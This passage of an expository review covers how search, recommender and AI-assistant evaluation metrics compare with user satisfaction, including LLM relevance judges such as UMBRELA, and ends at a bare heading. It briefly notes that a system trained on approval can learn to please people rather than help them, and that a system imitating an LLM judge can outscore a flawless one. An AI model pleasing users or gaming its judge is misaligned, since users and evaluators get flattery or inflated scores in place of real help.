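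Their method of finding such pairs can also help diagnose the problem. It compares how many relevant results each list has returned by each rank. If one list never falls behind, every reasonable metric for a reader who starts at the top must score it at least as high as the other. If the lead changes, which list scores higher depends on the assumed reader. An evaluator can therefore sort the cases in which people disagreed with the metric by whether the lead changes. If it does in most of them, a different value of *p* or a different metric may well help. If people prefer lists that were behind all the way down, no change to the assumed reader will explain it, and the problem is probably in the labels or outside the list.

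Moffat and Mackenzie want researchers to report a single metric, chosen to suit the system's users, and to check it with this comparison. Researchers commonly report half a dozen metrics instead and hope that they agree.

### Relevance and usefulness

A reader model cannot help much if the labels measure the wrong thing. An assessor sees a query and a document and decides whether they match, but the searcher has a task to finish and has already read other pages.

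*When does Relevance Mean Usefulness and User Satisfaction in Web Search?* (2016) measured the difference in a laboratory study, whose design Liu describes in *Understanding Web Search Satisfaction in a Heterogeneous Environment*. Twenty-nine undergraduates worked on 12 search tasks, such as finding the baggage restrictions for a flight to the United States. They used a four-level scale to rate the usefulness of each page they opened and a five-level scale to rate their satisfaction with each query. Nine assessors, who saw only the query and the document, then labelled the relevance of the clicked pages and the top five results. Three assessors labelled each page.

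The correlation between relevance and usefulness was 0.33. Pages that the assessors called irrelevant were seldom useful, but many relevant pages were not useful either. High relevance seems to be necessary for usefulness but far from sufficient.

When the two ratings of a clicked page disagreed, the page was usually relevant but useless, often because it repeated something the person had already read, or because the person only glanced at it while the assessor read it carefully. Less often, a page that barely matched the current query helped with the task as a whole. For example, someone who searches for carry-on liquids may find a general page of baggage rules useful, but an assessor who sees only the query will give it a low relevance rating.

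People also differ in how relevant a page has to be before it is useful to them, so one set of relevance labels cannot fit both a searcher who accepts marginal pages and one who rejects them. In *Metric and Relevance Mismatch in Retrieval Evaluation*, Scholer and Turpin (2009) sorted searchers by their "relevance profiles", meaning how likely each searcher was to judge documents of each relevance level useful. They found that well-estimated profiles gave further insight into when results from a test collection carry over to real searches.

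An evaluator can check for this cause by asking participants to rate the usefulness of the pages they opened and comparing these ratings with the stored labels. A metric that gives less credit to repeated content would close part of the gap. The rest depends on what each person already knows and is trying to do, which an assessor who sees only the query and the page cannot label.

### Searchers who make up for a bad list

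People can make up for a bad list of results by typing another query. *User Adaptation* (Smith and Kantor) describes the experiment with results from rank 300, which tried to observe this. Searchers looked for good sources for an imaginary boss, using what they were led to believe was ordinary Google. Whoever found the most good sources and the fewest bad ones would win $40. For the middle four of the 12 topics, one group kept the ordinary results, and another got results from rank 300 onwards, shown as if they were the top results. The third group got an inconsistent mixture, mostly from rank 300 but occasionally from rank 120 or rank 1.

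Neither group with degraded results took longer or found significantly fewer good sources. People with consistently bad results increased their query rate by 0.27 queries a minute relative to the change in the control group. The average search involved 5.5 queries in 6.5 minutes. The group with the erratic mixture of results did not speed up. Both groups were better than the controls at recognising a good source when one appeared.

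Smith and Kantor conclude that the groups given degraded results were as successful as the others, but their data do not rule out a substantial loss. Relative to the controls, people given consistently bad results found 0.6 fewer good sources per topic, and the average was only 1.7. The standard error was 0.41, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 1.4 sources to a gain of 0.2. The share of bad sources among those they saved also rose significantly, by 22 percentage points relative to the controls. Nearly two-thirds of the apparent improvement in recognising good sources came from the control group getting worse at it. Smith and Kantor suggest that people with plenty of good results may pick a few and move on.

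Other experiments also provide evidence that searchers adapt, though not always by typing more. Smith and Kantor point out that in Turpin and Hersh's experiment with factual questions, people using the weaker system typed three times as many queries to answer about the same number of questions. *Fading Away* (2013) compared a commercial search system with a deliberately degraded version of it. With the degraded version, searchers avoided choosing the poor results, but they read to the same depth, reworded their queries as often and took as long as with the original.

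An evaluator who suspects compensation should therefore look at both effort and choice. If two systems produce equal success but people using one of them search harder or choose more carefully, the metric may have scored the lists correctly, and the measure of success may have been too coarse to show the difference. Equal query counts don't rule out compensation, since people may have adapted only by being choosier. The cash prize probably also encouraged Smith and Kantor's searchers to persist, whereas someone looking for a recipe might just give up.

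### Effort, expectations and whole sessions

Success and satisfaction can differ even when both are measured properly. *“Satisfaction with Failure” or “Unsatisfied Success”* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) compares the two directly. In a talk of the same name, Matsumura (2018) reports that people were satisfied with a failed search in 28.3% of cases and dissatisfied with a successful one in 12.0%. A metric that predicted success perfectly would therefore still be wrong about satisfaction in about 40% of cases.

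Cases where users were satisfied despite a failure were more than twice as common as cases where they were dissatisfied despite a success, probably because people often can't tell that an answer is wrong or incomplete. It isn't obvious that a metric should match users' satisfaction when the system has failed. A developer who wants people to come back may want it to, but a hospital library presumably wants its doctors to find the right answer even if they are dissatisfied.

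A metric can subtract a penalty for user effort, but a penalty tuned on one population could be wrong for another. In *Behavior-based evaluation of session satisfaction* (2018), the satisfaction of Chinese-speaking users rose fairly steadily with measures of outcome, such as the number of clicks that led to a visit of at least a minute. Most measures of effort had no such steady relationship with satisfaction. These users put in little effort when the results were excellent, because they finished quickly, and also when the results were terrible, because they gave up. They worked hardest when the results were between these extremes. In an earlier study, English-speaking users of Bing kept trying when results were poor, so less effort went with more satisfaction.

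What satisfies users also depends on the task. According to *Understanding User Satisfaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2016), completing the task is very important when someone asks a voice assistant to make a phone call, but the amount of effort is key when they are planning a night out. The study also found that satisfaction with a whole task cannot be reduced to satisfaction with its individual queries. For example, a user planning an evening may find each answer decent but still be dissatisfied overall if the assistant forgets the restaurant between questions.

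Expectations are harder to measure, and asking about them can change them. Smith and Kantor had people predict, before each search, how many sources they would find, and suspect that some people stopped searching once they had found that many, even though there were more to find.

Evaluators can test for a session effect by collecting one rating after each query and another at the end of the task. If the metric tracks the ratings of single queries but not the final one, it is missing something about the sequence. Some metrics add up gains over several queries, but they still need a rule for how much effort, repetition and a bad ending lower the total, and the evidence on effort suggests that no single rule will suit everyone.

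### Reasons outside relevance

Asking people why they disagreed with a metric is sometimes the simplest way to find out. Sanderson and colleagues sorted their crowd workers' comments into fifteen classes, which the table groups by what an evaluator would need to detect each reason. A comment could fall into several classes, and the table leaves out 181 comments that were too vague to classify.

| Reason for preferring a list | Mentions | What could register it |
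|---|---|---|
| On topic, more relevant, more good results or fewer irrelevant ones | 731 | Ordinary relevance labels |
| A particular link, such as an official site | 265 | A top grade for that page |
| Good results higher up | 69 | A discount by rank |
| A wider range of results, or no duplicates | 77 | A score for the list as a whole |
| Clearer or more descriptive presentation | 36 | Ratings of the page as displayed |
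| Authority, advertising, dead links, language, free access | 48 | Extra labels for each page |

Most of the reasons concern things that a test collection can already measure. Practical complaints, such as those about presentation, authority and advertising, account for about 6% of all mentions. This probably underestimates their share in ordinary use, because the workers decided quickly from titles, addresses and short extracts, and people who read the pages will notice more pop-ups.

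The 265 mentions of a particular link are more troublesome. The labels in this collection recorded only whether a page was relevant, so a fan page and the official site could count the same. nDCG agreed with the majority in 14 of 18 cases (78%) when the imagined searcher wanted a specific site, and in 64% of cases when they wanted information on a subject. The difference is not statistically significant, and 18 cases is a very small sample, but a metric could plausibly do better when one page is obviously right.

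Metrics can also be changed to account for range. Many queries have several meanings or aspects, and the researchers tested metrics that reward a list for covering more of them. The simplest, which measures the share of meanings covered, agreed with the majority on 54 of 78 pairs of lists (69%), about as well as more elaborate formulas. Presentation is harder to quantify. *The influence of presentation and performance on user satisfaction* (2024) notes that researchers have typically studied presentation and retrieval scores separately, and describes an experiment that examined both together by giving different groups of people different layouts of a news search interface. When two live systems differ in both ranking and layout, either could cause a difference in satisfaction.

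### What a better metric can repair

A better formula can correct the normalisation and the assumptions about the reader, and better labels can account for official sites, spam, dead links and duplicates. Compensation, prior knowledge and expectations limit every metric computed from a list and a file of labels, because they depend on a user who takes no part in the evaluation. Session effects can be captured only in part, since a metric can score a recorded series of queries, but the recording doesn't show what the user would have typed after a different list.

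Defenders of metrics have a good reply, though. Much of the poor record comes from feeding the formula the wrong documents, and scores built on what people actually opened track satisfaction much better. The 2016 study of relevance and usefulness has the best evidence for this, because it put different inputs into the same DCG formula and correlated the results with satisfaction:

| Input to DCG | All 935 queries | 637 queries with clicks only in the top five |
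|---|---|---|
| Assessors' relevance labels, top five results | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Assessors' relevance labels, clicked results in order of clicking | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Users' usefulness ratings, clicked results in order of clicking | 0.72 | 0.75 |

When the score uses real clicks instead of an assumed reader, it accounts for 25% of the variation in satisfaction, up from 9%. Replacing relevance labels with usefulness labels raises this to 52%. So in this study, both the assumed reader and the relevance labels made the score a much worse predictor of satisfaction.

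How the pages' usefulness was combined also mattered. Adding up the usefulness of every clicked page gave a correlation of 0.57, while taking only the most useful page gave 0.75. People seem to judge a search largely by the best thing they found, so a metric that adds credit for each further page will overrate long lists of fairly good ones.

Some of the improvement is probably an artefact, because the same person rated the pages and the search, and a good mood or a generous habit would raise both ratings. The step from 0.30 to 0.50 is more convincing because it used the assessors' labels throughout. But the score in that step used clicks from the same search whose satisfaction it predicted. A metric that models an average reader from past clicks has less information and can't be expected to do as well. Researchers also can't compute the click-based score for a new system until people have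 used it, so it lacks the main advantage of a test collection.

The meaning of a click can change, too. Search companies have long treated a visit of more than 30 seconds as a good sign. Many results pages now open with an AI overview, a summary written by a language model. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* that a long visit to a page listed below the overview may mean that the overview failed to answer the question, or that it answered the question and made the reader curious about something else.

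To address this, they use a language model to interpret each action in context. The model receives the query, the overview, the user's actions and the text of any page the user saw or opened. It marks each action as a sign of satisfaction, dissatisfaction or neither, and then predicts the rating from 1 to 5 that the user gave the overview. Wang and colleagues found that it predicted the ratings better than the existing methods they compared it with, both on 554 queries from a laboratory study and on 6,589 from a commercial search engine.

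## Checking scores for recommenders and AI assistants against their users

Recommender systems pick films, products or posts for people who have typed no query. Search assessors can label documents that no user has seen, but recommender systems seldom have such labels, because only the user knows what they would have liked. Developers of recommender systems instead use logs of what people clicked, bought or rated.

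### Replaying a log

In the usual offline test, which involves no live users, a developer hides part of each person's history, trains the recommender on the rest, and checks how many of the hidden items it ranks near the top. Recall@20, for example, is the share of hidden items that appear in the first twenty places.

The hidden items are a poor sample of what people would have liked. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) calls this problem exposure bias: users see only some of the items, so a missing click doesn't always mean dislike. Suppose a music service has shown someone 100 songs and she played ten of them, but she would have enjoyed 500 others that she was never shown. A new recommender that suggested only those other songs would score zero, while one that imitated the old system would score well. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*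 (2021) points out that search evaluation has some protection against this because pooling draws on several systems. A recommender's log usually reflects what a single system showed.

Popular items also distort offline tests, which reward a recommender for predicting pages that readers would have opened anyway. In *Predicting Online Performance of News Recommender Systems Through Richer Evaluation Metrics* (2015), Maksai, Garcin and Faltings explain that recommending popular items is usually accurate but has little effect, since people have already come across them elsewhere. Click-through rate, the share of recommendations that people click on, is closer to what a site owner wants to know.

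Garcin, Faltings and colleagues (2014), in *Offline and online evaluation of news recommender systems at swissinfo.ch*, found that recommending the most popular stories was the best strategy offline but the worst one live on the Swiss news site. A method that built a profile of each reader during the visit raised click-through by up to 35%.

News may be an extreme case, because the popular stories are already on the front page. But Stella, Rossetti and Zanker (2016), in *Contrasting offline and online results when evaluating recommendation algorithms*, compared algorithms offline and live with the same participants, and the two rankings clearly contradicted each other. Differences between the people in the log and the people in the live test can't explain that. Beel (2015), in *Towards Effective Research-Paper Recommender Systems and User Modeling based on Mind Maps*, also found that offline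 tests often could not predict clicks or ratings, in a study of 430,893 research-paper recommendations to 4,700 users.

Researchers can see how much of the trouble comes from missing feedback by collecting that feedback. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) uses two datasets for which this had been done. In one, 51 users of the film site MovieLens said how interested they were in films pooled from several recommenders. The other covers 1,411 users of the Chinese video app Kuaishou and 3,327 short videos, with viewing data for 99.6% of the possible user-video pairs.

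They trained about a hundred versions of common recommenders on the ordinary logs and ranked them by nDCG twice, once on held-out log data and once on the denser feedback. Kendall's τ measures agreement between the two rankings. It is the share of pairs of versions that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders.

For films that people were very interested in, with lists of ten, τ was between 0.17 and 0.29, depending on how the researchers set up the log test. At 0.29, ignoring ties, about 65% of pairs of versions were in the right order on the log. The two versions that did best on the denser feedback never ranked higher than 22nd on the log. On Kuaishou, every τ was negative, from −0.17 to −0.59, so a developer would have done better to choose the version with the lower log score.

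The Kuaishou result may be partly due to the reference as well as the log. The Kuaishou feedback is the watch ratio, the time someone spent on a video divided by the video's length, and people can easily watch an eight-second clip twice without liking it. A model that ranks videos by their average watch ratio, in the same order for everyone, came third on the denser feedback. Parajuli and colleagues also mention that this dataset doesn't preserve the order of events, and they did not isolate the cause of the reversal.

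No single test design was best throughout. When the target was a list of ten films, scoring each recommender on a sample of 1,000 items, weighted towards popular ones, gave slightly better agreement than scoring it on all items (0.29 against 0.26). With lists of 100, using the sample gave much worse agreement (0.18 against 0.43).

### Correcting the log, and what normalising does to it

A developer can also reweight the log to allow for what people had a chance to see. Suppose everyone looks at the first video in a feed but only half get as far as the third. If the log records a like for the third video, and a new ranking would put that video first, the like should count double, because twice as many people would have seen it. A like for a video that drops from first to third should count half. In general:

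estimated reward = (1/*n*) × Σ *c* × P(seen at new rank) / P(seen at old rank)

Here *n* is the number of logged recommendations, and *c* is 1 if the user liked the item and 0 if not. *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric* (Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko, 2024) shows that this formula is a form of DCG. The chance of being seen at the new rank is the discount, and *c* divided by the chance of being seen at the old rank replaces the assessor's grade. The usual logarithmic discount also gives the half used in this example.

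The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, only if three conditions hold. Whether a user sees an item must depend only on its position. Whether they like it must not depend on the other items or on earlier sessions. The old system must also have had some chance of showing everything the new one would show. Weighting cannot correct for the 500 songs that nobody saw, because they have no plays to weight.

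Jeunen and colleagues tested the estimate on a short-video platform during a week-long live experiment with over 40 million users. For each day, they correlated the offline score with the rewards users gave. The table shows the correlations for the new ranking, using both DCG with all the corrections and its normalised version.

| Feed and reward | DCG | nDCG |
|---|---|---|
| Main feed, explicit (such as likes) | 0.91 | −0.80 |
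| Main feed, implicit (such as watching to the end) | 0.17 | −0.32 |
| "More like this" feed, explicit | 0.49 | −0.34 |
| "More like this" feed, implicit | 0.88 | −0.77 |

Only the correlations of 0.91 and 0.88 are statistically significant, and the p-values imply that each correlation is based on just five or six daily points. The pattern still fits the theory. Clicking on a video in the main feed takes the user out of the feed, so whether they watch one video to the end depends heavily on the others. This violates the condition that rewards are independent.

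The negative correlations for nDCG look alarming, and normalising can indeed reverse the order of two systems. As with search topics, the trouble comes from combining users who have different amounts to gain. In this example, adapted from Jeunen and colleagues, a system has room for one video:

| Recommendation | Value to user 1 | Value to user 2 | Average DCG | Average nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
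| Video A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Video B | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.50 |

Video B produces more value in total, but nDCG caps user 2's large gain at 1, so A scores higher. Normalising after averaging, by dividing the average DCG by the average ideal DCG, keeps the order that plain DCG gives. Whether the reversal is a fault depends on the aim. Plain DCG gives heavy users more weight, which suits a platform that counts likes, but someone who wants every user served about equally well might prefer nDCG.

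Jeunen and colleagues then asked whether differences in the scores matched differences between the old and new systems. They had 20 significant live improvements, from five days and four kinds of reward, and both DCG and nDCG favoured the better system in all 20. This is mildly reassuring for nDCG, which had got the daily changes wrong. But the new system was better in every case they chose, so a score that always favoured the new system would have done equally well.

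### Engagement and what people say they want

A live test can still measure the wrong thing. In Beel's study, click-through and users' ratings of the recommended papers correlated at 0.78, so clicks were a decent guide to opinion there. Engagement is harder to interpret on a social media feed, because people also stop to look at things that annoy them.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Twitter, whose ranking algorithm predicted whether a user would reply to a tweet, share it or linger on it. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 users. For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked, and the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether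 they wanted to see tweets like each one.

Users rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm only slightly higher than the latest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations (p = 0.022). They rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower (p = 0.005), and these were also much angrier and more hostile to the other side. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm makes people spend more time on the site, so it was a success by that measure.

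Milli and colleagues did not ask whether people were satisfied with their visit as a whole, though someone might dislike several tweets and still be glad they looked. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Still, it is hard to attribute the result to who took part, because the study randomized the order and compared responses within each person.

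Ranking by stated preference also has a drawback. When the researchers rebuilt each timeline from the ten tweets the person had rated highest, anger and partisanship fell, but mostly because tweets from the other political side disappeared. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a real platform with more tweets might avoid this. The result still suggests that approval is an imperfect target too, and a system trained on approval can learn to please people rather than help them.

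### Scores for conversation

Stored labels can't cover a whole conversation, but researchers can score one reply at a time. At first they borrowed scores from machine translation, such as BLEU and METEOR, which measure how closely a program's reply resembles the one a real person gave. If someone asks "Shall we see a film tonight?" and the recorded answer is "Sorry, I have to work", a reasonable reply such as "Great, which one?" shares no words with it and scores about zero. Unlike translations, which have to convey a given meaning, acceptable replies in a conversation can differ widely in meaning. *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification* (2016) lists this range of acceptable replies among the scores' main drawbacks.

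*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) compared such scores with people's judgements of the replies. The two correlated very weakly for chat on Twitter and not at all for technical support conversations about the operating system Ubuntu.

An older method, *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997), started from users' ratings to compare spoken telephone assistants with different strengths. One train timetable assistant confirmed every detail and got more of them right, while another took less than half as many turns, and nobody could say whether accuracy or fewer turns mattered more to callers.

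Their method writes each task down as a list of details that the caller and the assistant must exchange, such as departure city and time. Task success is the share of details that come out right, P(A), corrected for the share that would agree by chance, P(E):

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

With invented data for 100 calls to each assistant, the careful one gets 79.5% of the details right and the quick one 59%. Chance agreement is 7.9%, so κ is 0.78 and 0.56. The costs *c* are things like the number of turns or repairs, and the overall score is:

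performance = α × *N*(κ) − Σ *wᵢ* × *N*(*cᵢ*)

*N* converts each measure to standard deviations above or below its average, so the measures can be added. The weights α and *w* come from a linear regression on callers' satisfaction ratings, so the designer doesn't have to guess them. Suppose the careful assistant is half a standard deviation above average on both success and length, and the quick one is half a standard deviation below on both. The careful one then scores higher if α is larger than *w*.

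*Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) reports that PARADISE was still a common baseline more than two decades later, but the method has limits. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that when researchers fitted the weights on one system and tried them on another, the predictions were much better for one of the systems tested than for another. The same experiments showed that the method could not distinguish between groups of users. PARADISE also needs a definite list of details that the system must get right, and a person who wants help with a speech or a worrying symptom cannot supply one.

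### AI assistants and the people who use them

Developers mostly score today's assistants on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers that the model works on alone. In medicine, high benchmark scores have turned out to be a poor guide to how well people do when they use the model. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors and asked which conditions might explain the symptoms and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used a randomly assigned language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

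When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

A relevant condition came up in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o. Some of the model's knowledge was therefore lost because it never suggested a relevant condition, often after people had left out symptoms. About as much was lost later, when people did not include the right suggestion in their final answer. A better medical benchmark score would do little to reduce this second loss.

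The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, reproducing a little over half of the fall from 94.9%. They were more informative than the benchmark, but a developer who relied on them would have expected the assistants to be nearly twice as useful as they were. Real people probably describe their symptoms less completely than a model that has the whole scenario in its instructions. All three assistants date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, but that has to be measured with people too.

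The evidence for automatic scores is more favourable in programming. In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), Mozannar, Chen and colleagues had 243 programmers work with one of seven language models. Models with better benchmark scores made the programmers more productive, but the gains were not proportional to the gaps in scores. The programmers' preferences did not correlate with their performance.

People can also misjudge whether an assistant helped at all. In a 2025 trial by the evaluation group METR, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on a random half. They took 19% longer with the tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, but the developers' misjudgment of their own speed is a reason not to measure productivity by satisfaction ratings. In customer service, the customer's judgment can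 disagree with an automatic check of whether the task succeeded.

### Choosing the outcome first

The developer has to pick the human outcome before looking for a score that predicts it. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, give an example from the German online shop OTTO. They trained one model whose balance between predicting clicks and predicting orders they could adjust after training. They computed offline scores at five settings, split the shop's users at random into five groups, and gave each group one setting for two weeks. Then they used regression to predict what users did from the offline scores.

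A 1% rise in Recall@20 went with a 0.9% rise in click-through but a 0.2% fall in conversion, the share of clicks that led to an order. A team that tuned for recall would have lowered its conversion rate. A second score, the share of clicked items in the top twenty that the user also ordered, predicted conversion, and the product of the two scores predicted the number of units sold.

The method needs only one model for all groups, but its significance tests make the results look stronger than they are. They treat 26.5 million recommendations as separate observations, although each score took only five different values. With five versions, a correlation has to exceed 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level; with twenty, it has to exceed 0.44. The five settings were also variants of one model. When Maksai and colleagues plotted offline metrics against each other, the points often formed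 a separate cluster for each algorithm, so a relationship within one family of models may not hold for another.

Developers should therefore include different kinds of system, and test changes instead of levels:

change in outcome = *a* + *b* × change in score

If *b* is clearly positive, a higher score tends to mean a better outcome. The distinction matters because nDCG on the video platform gave the right comparison of the two systems, even though its daily levels tended to fall when users' rewards rose. One score may also not be enough. On the Swiss news data, Maksai and colleagues found that measures of how much recommendations varied between readers, and of how surprising they were, were about as important as accuracy for predicting click-through.

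The fitted relationship then needs to be tested on later launches that were not used to fit it. Companies tend to launch only versions that scored well offline, so the data cover a narrow range of scores. At least a few launches should be low-scoring versions, because otherwise nobody will find out whether users would have preferred them.

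## Replacing human relevance assessors with a language model

Labelling is the expensive part of building a test collection. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* reports that labelling for a typical task at NIST, the US standards agency that runs TREC, takes six contractors two to four weeks. A language model can produce the labels in hours and for much less money. Relevance labelling is the simplest kind of simulated judgement, because the model only has to read a query and a document and return a grade, rather than rate a whole conversation.

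### From prompt to label

In *UMBRELA* (2024), Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues released a free program of that name that does this with OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each document in the pool, it puts the query and the passage into a fixed prompt that defines four grades:

- 0: the passage has nothing to do with the query
- 1: it seems related but does not answer the query
- 2: it has some answer, perhaps unclear or buried in other material
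- 3: it is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer

The prompt then has the model consider what the searcher probably wanted, rate how well the passage matches that intent and how trustworthy it is, and give one overall grade. The evaluator uses this grade in place of an assessor's label and computes nDCG or any other metric as usual.

UMBRELA copies a method from Microsoft's search engine Bing, which has used relevance labels from a language model for most of its offline tests since late 2022. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, tested the method on a TREC collection from 2004. They had a version of GPT-4 relabel 3,000 topic-document pairs, 1,000 from each of the assessors' three grades (not relevant, relevant and highly relevant).

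### Agreement on single labels

The share of labels on which two judges agree can mislead. If 95% of documents are irrelevant, a program that calls everything irrelevant agrees with the assessor 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa (κ), which PARADISE uses to score task success, corrects for this. It is again (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)), but here P(A) is the share of labels on which the two judges agree, and P(E) is the share expected by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. A κ of 1 is complete agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For the best of the 32 prompts that Thomas and colleagues compared, the percentages they report imply roughly these counts, with the two relevant grades merged:

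| | Assessor: relevant | Assessor: not relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Model: relevant | 1,580 | 100 |
| Model: not relevant | 420 | 900 |

The model and the assessors agreed on 2,480 of the 3,000 documents, so P(A) is 0.83. The model labelled 56% of the documents relevant and the assessors 67%, so P(E) is 0.56 × 0.67 + 0.44 × 0.33 = 0.52, and κ is 0.64. For comparison, Thomas and colleagues calculate a κ of 0.52 between two groups of trained assessors who labelled other TREC documents.

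One reason for caution about the κ of 0.64 is that it came from the best of 32 prompts, and the worst reached only 0.20. Asking for separate ratings of topic and trustworthiness raised κ by 0.21 on average, while asking the model to imagine several judges lowered it by 0.13. When the researchers reworded the best prompt in 42 ways, κ ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, and they could not see why some wordings did better.

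κ also depends on the mix of documents. Two-thirds of this sample was relevant, but only 5.6% of the collection's labelled documents are. If the model made errors at the same rates across all the labelled documents as it did in the sample, κ would be about 0.4, and only about a third of the documents it classified as relevant would be relevant.

### Agreement on the ranking of systems

An evaluator usually cares more about whether the labels put systems in the right order. Upadhyay and colleagues measured both kinds of agreement on five years of a TREC passage search task, with 35 to 62 submitted systems a year:

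| TREC year | Labels, four grades (κ) | Labels, relevant or not (κ) | Ranking of systems by nDCG@10 (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 2020 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| 2021 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| 2022 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| 2023 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.91 |

The two sets of labels agree only moderately on individual items but rank systems in nearly the same order. A τ of 0.9 means about 95% of pairs of systems are in the same order under both sets. Thomas and colleagues cite an older study in which two sets of human labels gave a τ of 0.94.

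GPT-4o's training data might have included the labels from these old collections. TREC 2024 was a cleaner test because the organisers took new topics from Bing's logs and released them only weeks before the deadline. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, compared UMBRELA's labels with those of NIST's assessors on 27 topics and 77 sets of results from 19 teams. When systems were ranked by nDCG@20, the τ between the rankings from the two sets of labels was 0.89. They concluded that UMBRELA's labels can replace manual ones for ranking systems in evaluations like TREC.

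UMBRELA was more lenient than the assessors. Of the 332 passages in an average topic's pool, the assessors gave the lowest grade to 172 and UMBRELA gave it to 108. For a topic about what Marius changed in the Roman empire, UMBRELA gave the highest grade to a page of quiz-style clues that described him without naming him. The assessor had marked that page as not relevant.

Agreement was also much weaker when the researchers ranked the systems on each topic separately, with τ averaging 0.55. The labels are therefore much less reliable for judging which system handles a particular query best.

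### Why wrong labels can still rank systems correctly

Suppose that 70% of system A's results are relevant, 50% of B's and 30% of C's. An LLM judge labels 80% of the relevant results as relevant, but also 30% of the irrelevant ones. If a system's true precision is *p*, its measured precision will on average be:

0.8 × *p* + 0.3 × (1 − *p*) = 0.3 + 0.5 × *p*

| System | True precision | Same error rates for every system | More false positives for B |
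|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

In the middle column, a quarter of the labels are wrong and κ is only 0.5, but the systems are still ranked correctly. This is because every system's score follows the same formula, which rises with true precision, and chance errors average out over many documents. The errors do halve the gaps between scores, so the evaluator needs more topics to detect a given difference between systems.

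In the last column, the judge wrongly accepts 60% of B's irrelevant results instead of 30%, which puts B first. The judge could make these extra errors if B chooses its results with a similar language model, which is misled by the same passages. Adding topics would only make the wrong ranking look more certain, and κ barely reveals the problem, since it falls only from 0.5 to 0.4. The ranking depends on whether the errors fall evenly on all the systems, which an overall κ cannot show.

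Errors in relevance judgments can affect the best systems more than others, as shown by an experiment that Ian Soboroff of NIST recounts in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*. In 2001 he and two colleagues picked documents at random from TREC's pools and treated them as relevant. The best systems then looked like the worst. Later researchers explained that systems score well on a random set by finding documents that many other systems also find, whereas the best systems find relevant documents that the others miss.

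### The claim that a judge sets a ceiling

Soboroff argues that a model's labels cannot measure any system that is better than the model. He claims that judging and searching are the same task, since both predict whether a document is relevant, so anyone who trusted a model as a judge would use it as the search engine.

There is now good evidence that re-ranking and judging relevance are interchangeable, at least in practice. A re-ranker is a program that reorders the top results of a quicker search. In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) turned eight re-rankers into judges by having each one output "relevant" or "not relevant". These judges matched or beat UMBRELA, a judge based on a language model, in roughly 40–50% of comparisons.

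But a judge can have resources that a search engine lacks. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) suggests that the judge might be too expensive to run as a search engine, or might have access to more facts. The cost argument is weak, because a developer can run an expensive model on just the top few dozen results. The information argument is stronger, and Soboroff accepts it. If a judge has learned from human labels for the test topics, it has information that the systems lack, so researchers can use its labels to evaluate them.

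TREC used a language model as a judge in 2025, in a task on predicting which of many language models can answer a question. NIST staff wrote correct answers to 37 questions, and GPT-5 graded the models' responses against those answers (*Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track*, 2026).

Soboroff next argues that no system can score higher than the answer key. A system that improves on the key must disagree with it somewhere, and each disagreement lowers its score. This is true, but it also applies to human labels, as he acknowledges. Nor does it follow that a better system will score lower than a worse one. In the example above, a flawless system that returned only relevant documents would score 0.80, well ahead of A's 0.65.

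Only a system that imitates the judge would outscore the flawless system. It would return only documents the judge accepts and score a perfect 1.00, even though just 73% of its results would be relevant if half the candidates were. The ceiling therefore does the most harm when systems resemble the judge, which Soboroff expects to be the normal case because developers build search systems from the same leading models.

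He adds that a new system will find documents that nobody has labelled, which by convention count as irrelevant. Because a language model's labels are cheap, *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) has the model judge every document that any system returns, including systems added later. The new documents then get a label, though it may still be wrong if the new system is better than the judge at identifying relevant documents.

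### Circularity

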